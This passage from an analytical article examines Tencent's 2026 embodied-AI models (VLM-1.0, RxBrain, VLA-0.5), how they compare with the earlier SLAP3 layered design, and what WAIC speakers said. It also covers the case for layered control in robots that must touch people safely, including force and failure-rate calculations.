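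Their other example, from the Chinese company Galbot, is closer to the Tairos idea of separate parts. A large model at the top calls on a middle level of skills such as navigating, grasping and opening drawers, which Galbot developed with synthetic data from simulation. The bottom level is the hardware. A developer could add a skill without retraining the top model, as long as that model calls it at the right times.

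Other Chinese surveys use different layers. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *基于大模型的具身智能系统综述*, divide control into four levels (demand, task, planning and action). *A review of embodied intelligence systems* (2025), from Kunming University of Science and Technology, uses three layers (perception, world modelling and structured strategies). A "layer" can therefore mean a level of control or a category of research, and readers can learn little about a robot from the number of layers unless they also know what passes between them.

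The routes are also merging. *Kairos3.1 4B robot 480P* describes one end-to-end architecture that understands a scene, generates possible futures and predicts robot actions, thereby combining the end-to-end and world-model routes. Xu and colleagues expect such combinations to become an important trend. Zhang told Zheng Xutong in July 2026 that the technology for embodied intelligence had not converged, and that the industry's attention had moved from vision-language-action models to world models within a year.

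No independent researcher is known to have discussed SLAP3 by name. In their review of Chinese frameworks, Xu and colleagues cover Lu Cewu's PIE (perception, imagination, execution) and Sun Changyin's ABCDE (AI, body, control, decision, embodied AI), and add their own, DREAM, which centres on a digital copy of the robot's surroundings. They do not mention SLAP in that discussion, and their examples of layered robots come from Figure AI and Galbot.

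## New models and the debate over layered robots, 2026

On 18 July 2026, a year after the Tairos launch, Tencent presented three robot models at WAIC in Shanghai, along with two pieces of agent software that connect them. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 handles visual and spatial understanding, RxBrain-1.0 plans and predicts future states, and Hy-Embodied-VLA-0.5 produces movements. Wei counts only two new models, probably because Tencent had already published the third model's paper in June.

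Tencent seems to have stopped using the name SLAP, which appears neither in its launch announcement nor on its Tairos website. Any continuity between the new models and SLAP3 is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Robotics X and Futian Laboratory developed both sets of models and Zhang is a project sponsor and corresponding author of the RxBrain paper.

### VLM-1.0: understanding the scene

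*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model with about 30 billion parameters. The model uses a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token (a small piece of text or image) to a few specialized parts of the network, so only about 3 billion parameters are active per token. This reduces computation, but the whole model must still be stored. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 60 gigabytes, which is a lot for a computer inside a robot.

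The team trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, with partial credit for answers that were nearly right. When the model points to a spot in an image, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − d/200),

where d is the distance from the correct spot in the image coordinates. A point 50 units from the handle of a cup would earn 0.75. The trained model then generated worked solutions, and the team kept about a million good ones to retrain an earlier version. Finally, the team trained one copy for precise measurement and another for decisions, and merged the two.

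VLM-1.0 averaged 65.6 across 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the best rival of similar size, and 57.2 for Tencent's previous small model. On Where2Place, which tests whether a model can point to a suitable place for an object, it came last of the five models in the main comparison.

Tencent's team tested the competing models from outside the company itself, and scores from such tests depend heavily on the set-up. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano scores 31.9 in the VLM-1.0 paper but 52.6 in Tencent's RxBrain paper. The higher score would have tied VLM-1.0's.

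The model also steered a virtual agent through scans of real buildings, where each move changed what the agent saw next. In buildings absent from its training data, it followed route instructions better than earlier methods that used only ordinary camera images. Unlike questions about photographs, this test is closed-loop, but it doesn't involve handling objects. By November, *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in first-person video, listed VLM-1.0 among its models.

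### RxBrain: plans with pictures

RxBrain has 6.2 billion parameters and builds on an April release, *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026). It writes one step of a plan, generates an image of the expected result, takes that image as input and continues with the next step. For the tea robot, it might write "grasp the cup by the handle" and then generate an image of fingers around the handle. The robot could later compare this image with the camera's view to check whether the step had worked.

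According to *RxBrain* (2026), the training data came from about 50,000 hours of video, including recordings of robots and first-person video of people. Software divided the videos into actions and paired each action with the change it caused. Zhang told reporters that the model works noticeably better than systems that use only text or simply join separate parts.

The team's planning test partly supports him. RxBrain scored 0.68 out of 1, while a separate language model and image editor working together scored 0.43. That language model was small, with 2 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show that modules are worse in general. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, did most of the grading. RxBrain's score also fell from 0.69 for two-step plans to 0.55 for eight-step plans as errors accumulated, and its pictures were less accurate than its text.

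On a separate set of questions, RxBrain was the best of six models at judging whether an action had succeeded, with 85.1%. But it chose the right response to an error only 72.7% of the time, while four of its five rivals did so at least 96% of the time.

The team also gave RxBrain an extra branch that outputs robot movements. In 100 trials of each of three household tasks, it succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 82% for π0.5 and 68% for π0, two models from the American company Physical Intelligence. With 300 trials per model, the five-point lead over π0.5 could still be due to chance. RxBrain may also have had an advantage because its earlier training included about 1,500 hours of recordings from Dobot's X-Trainer, the type of robot used for two of the three tasks.

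This Tencent experiment matters for the debate about layers because one network handled both planning and movement, which the company's product descriptions divide between a "brain" and a "cerebellum".

### VLA-0.5: turning goals into movement

*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) adds a movement network of 370 million parameters to the 4-billion-parameter version of HY-Embodied-0.5. The team first trained it on more than 10,000 hours of data from people using hand-held grippers, which external cameras tracked to within a millimetre. The model predicts how the gripper should move relative to its current position, and separate software converts this into joint movements for a particular robot.

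In RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation with 50 tasks, VLA-0.5 succeeded 90.9% of the time in tidy scenes and 90.1% in randomized ones, slightly ahead of the best rival, JoyAI-RA, at 90.5% and 89.3%. Removing the model's short visual memory lowered its success rate in tidy scenes by about two points, and also removing the 10,000 hours of real recordings lowered it by less than one more. The team attributes the recordings' small effect to the difference between them and the simulated scenes, and reports larger benefits on real robots.

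The best results came after the robot practised. When it made a mistake, an operator stopped it, returned it to an earlier state and demonstrated a correction. The team then trained the model towards the correction and away from the mistake. After three rounds, the robot succeeded in 99% of attempts at inserting bottles, 99% at fitting a pen cap and 98% at inserting a USB plug. A method that learned only from the corrections reached 93%, 88% and 86% on the same tasks. The robot thus learns from execution, which the classic sense-plan-act pipeline largely lacked, but it does so between working sessions and needs a person to spot the errors.

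VLA-0.5 maps images directly to actions, but it also has a layer beneath it that handles the fastest control. The model is slower than the robot's motor control loop, so it predicts one second of movement at a time, as 50 small steps. A separate program sends these steps to the robot while the model computes the next batch, and a smooth curve joins each batch to the next.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) warns that readers often can't tell whether a high success rate comes from the model's own ability or from careful adjustment by researchers. Tencent discloses some of this adjustment. On the humanoid Astribot S1, for instance, a fixed rule positions the head and torso, and the model controls only the arms and grippers. The team doesn't claim that VLA-0.5 can do new tasks without further training, because it considers its data insufficient.

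### How the new models compare with SLAP3

The software that connects the models is less well documented. Tencent calls TairosAgent an agent framework and Apexio an "always-on" agent. According to Ziniu News's *聚焦WAIC｜腾讯升级发布具身智能全栈方案，ADP 4.0海外版正式上线* (2026), the two combine the "brains", the "cerebellum" and the body into a system that keeps perceiving, deciding and acting. These descriptions leave out which program can interrupt a movement and what happens when two models' outputs conflict.

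GeniWorld, a world model Tencent developed with Tsinghua and other universities, is the company's only later release known by early December. CFi's *腾讯GENIWORLD模型发布 具身智能低成本化加速* (2026), a brief item for investors, reports that GeniWorld turns numerical robot actions into a visual form and predicts video of what would happen next.

The table matches the functions of the two generations. The matches are inferences from what the models do.

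| Function | SLAP3, 2025 | Closest counterpart, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning models | RxBrain, with some planning in VLM-1.0 |
| Perception | Multimodal perception models | VLM-1.0 |
| Movement | Joint perception-action models | VLA-0.5 |
| Predicting the scene | No separate class | RxBrain, then GeniWorld |
| Learning | No separate class | Training methods, including practice with corrections |
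| Coordination | No known counterpart | TairosAgent and Apexio |

The main addition is prediction. The models' roles also overlap more than the table shows, since VLM-1.0 answers planning questions and RxBrain answers perception questions. RxBrain and VLA-0.5 were developed from the same earlier model, so an upper and a lower level can share much of their training and still run separately.

### The "brain in a vat"

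Zhang introduced the new models with a comparison to the "brain in a vat", a philosophical thought experiment about a brain kept alive without a body and given artificial signals in place of real experience. In his view, today's most capable AI may not really understand where objects are or how to handle them, and it struggles to adjust while acting in a changing environment. Yangcheng Evening News reported him as saying that language is only one way intelligence expresses itself.

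This is a good description of what is missing in physical contact. A robot cannot learn from text how hard it is pressing on a particular cup at a given moment. But the description goes too far as a claim about AI in general, because software agents already act, observe the results and correct themselves in digital environments. The VLM-1.0 paper itself opens by crediting them with this ability.

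VLM-1.0 also fits poorly with a strong version of the argument. It improved on spatial tests by training on images, text and recorded tasks, without controlling a body. Its developers acknowledge that the navigation and ordering exercises in its reinforcement learning do not form a complete closed loop. Some spatial understanding can evidently come from recordings, though skills such as gripping a wet handle probably need feedback from touch.

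Zhang's complaint that vision-language-action models (VLAs) cannot predict is more specific. It fits VLA-0.5, which predicts its own movements but not the scene that will follow. It fits newer designs less well, such as Physical Intelligence's latest model, π0.7, which uses generated images of subgoals to guide its actions, according to the RxBrain paper. Zhang also sees VLAs and world models converging, as world models start to produce actions.

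Not every task needs explicit prediction. VLA-0.5 inserted bottles 99% of the time without it. Prediction should help more when a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, but none of Tencent's published tests isolates that benefit.

### Does the human brain justify layers?

Zhang argues that layers will last because they resemble the human brain, and at a coarse level they do. A reflex in the spinal cord pulls a person's hand away from a hot pan before they have thought about it, while slower processes decide what to cook.

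But the reason animals need layers may not apply to robots. Nerve signals are slow compared with electronic ones, so a short path through the spinal cord saves an animal time. In a robot, signals travel quickly, and the delay comes mostly from computing a large model's output. If engineers built a large model that could respond to touch within a millisecond, the practical case for a separate reflex layer would be much weaker. The argument therefore depends on computing speed, and the brain adds little beyond an example of a layered system that works.

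The brain's own divisions are also blurred, since its regions exchange signals in both directions and the cerebellum contributes to more than movement. An engineer could cite the brain to support either separate modules or one large network with specialized parts, like RxBrain with its movement branch.

Zhang's prediction is hard to disprove because it allows for any change inside the layers. A single network that turned camera and touch-sensor input directly into motor commands, fast enough for contact with people, would count against it. VLA-0.5 falls short of this because it depends on a separate program to keep the robot moving between its predictions.

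### What the forum speakers said

Other speakers at WAIC were more concerned with whether robots worked well enough to buy. Their comments below are about robots in general, and the published accounts do not connect them with SLAP.

At a round table in Tencent's forum, Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, described the gap between a robot that can do a job and one that is useful as "from 0.1 to 100". He said that humanoids in manufacturing were still at the stage of collaboration and experiment. He cited a production line in Nanchang, where AgiBot's robots handled more than 60,000 products in six days with a success rate of 99.99%. The robots had already run there around the clock for three or four months.

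Liu Min, who heads Bosch's robotics business in China, said factories want a cycle of under six seconds and an accuracy above 99%. For commercial settings such as shops, Liu said robots could cut a task from about 60 seconds to 30, but accuracy needed to rise above 90%. VLA-0.5 reached 99% on the bottle task but took 16 seconds on average. Liu was discussing other tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that speed may now be the harder target.

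Zhang Shanghang, a Peking University researcher who is not involved with SLAP, said that embodied intelligence had not solved generalization. Researchers design laboratory data and scenes in advance, and models then struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. The problem affects both layered and end-to-end robots. A planner that has never seen a spouted cup may give the wrong instruction, and a movement model may grip the spout.

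The closest thing to a defence of layers came at another forum, which AgiBot hosted the next day. In Leiphone's *姚卯青、张正友、徐丹飞等七位大佬同席* (2026), Wang Zunxuan of Genesis AI argues that a fast, intuitive action model is not enough in the real world and needs a slow reasoning model for long tasks. The attribution is shaky, because the same passage credits the results to another company, Dyna Robotics. Leiphone also attributes the Nanchang line to Dyna, while Wei and Xinzhiyuan's *WAIC华山论剑，罕见AI新共识* (2026) attributes it to AgiBot.

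Nobody in these accounts rejects layers outright. Ren Zhiyi of Physical Intelligence came closest to offering an alternative, with a single version of π0.7 that performs several complex tasks without separate training for each. He attributed the remaining difficulty to context, meaning the information a model gets about the task and the quality of its examples. Su Hang of Tsinghua University emphasized recovery from mistakes and reported a method that raised the success rate on long tasks from 8.3% to 35%. Ma Yecheng of Dyna argued that a general model that does many things unreliably has no commercial value, which suggests that buyers may care more about a robot's failure rate than about its number of layers.

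### Robots that touch people

Zhang's rule that robots must make no errors in contact with people applies especially to elder care, which he considers one of the hardest uses that Tencent is exploring. He gave Zheng the example of a robot that crushes an old person's bones while helping them stand. He demands 100% safety in homes, which has to come from both the robot's physical form and its intelligence.

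Zhang wants layers here mainly for speed. A robot that stumbles while holding someone needs a fast reaction from its lower level. Zhang said a VLA's decision cycle of about 100 milliseconds is far too slow for this, whereas touch feedback takes about one millisecond.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose an arm moves at speed v, touches a person and keeps moving for a time t before it reacts. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the force reaches

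F = kvt.

If an arm pushes against a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre at an assumed speed of 0.25 metres per second, the force is 2.5 newtons after 1 millisecond and 250 newtons after 100 milliseconds, about the weight of a 25-kilogram load. A fast lower layer could stop the arm long before the force got that high, even if the planner had frozen or produced an error. Engineers could also test that layer's force limit separately from the large models.

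The safe response for a fast layer depends on what the robot is doing. When a robot is reaching for a cup, stopping is usually harmless. When it is supporting an old man who has started to fall, a reflex that loosens the grip may protect his arm but let him fall and break his hip. The upper level has to signal to the lower one in advance that the robot is holding a person, and a layered design doesn't guarantee that this signal is correct. It also can't fix a broken force sensor or correct a bad decision to lift someone who should stay in bed.

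Some of a robot's safety has to come from its hardware. Tencent's massage robot Xiaoliu, the successor to its 2024 elder-care robot Xiaowu, uses cables to drive its joints, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯Robotics X实验室新一代示范性机器人“小六”首次公开亮相* (2026). Cable drives can keep heavy motors out of the moving limbs, so a collision does less damage regardless of what the software does.

Tests cannot establish Zhang's 100%, because a robot that completes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 perfect trials, that upper limit is one failure in a hundred. Even the Nanchang rate of 99.99% would mean about six failures in 60,000 attempts. A factory may accept that, but a nursing home could not if each failure injured a resident. Tencent says it has tested its models in elder-care services, but the robot trials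 in its papers involve bottles, glasses, cutlery and other objects.
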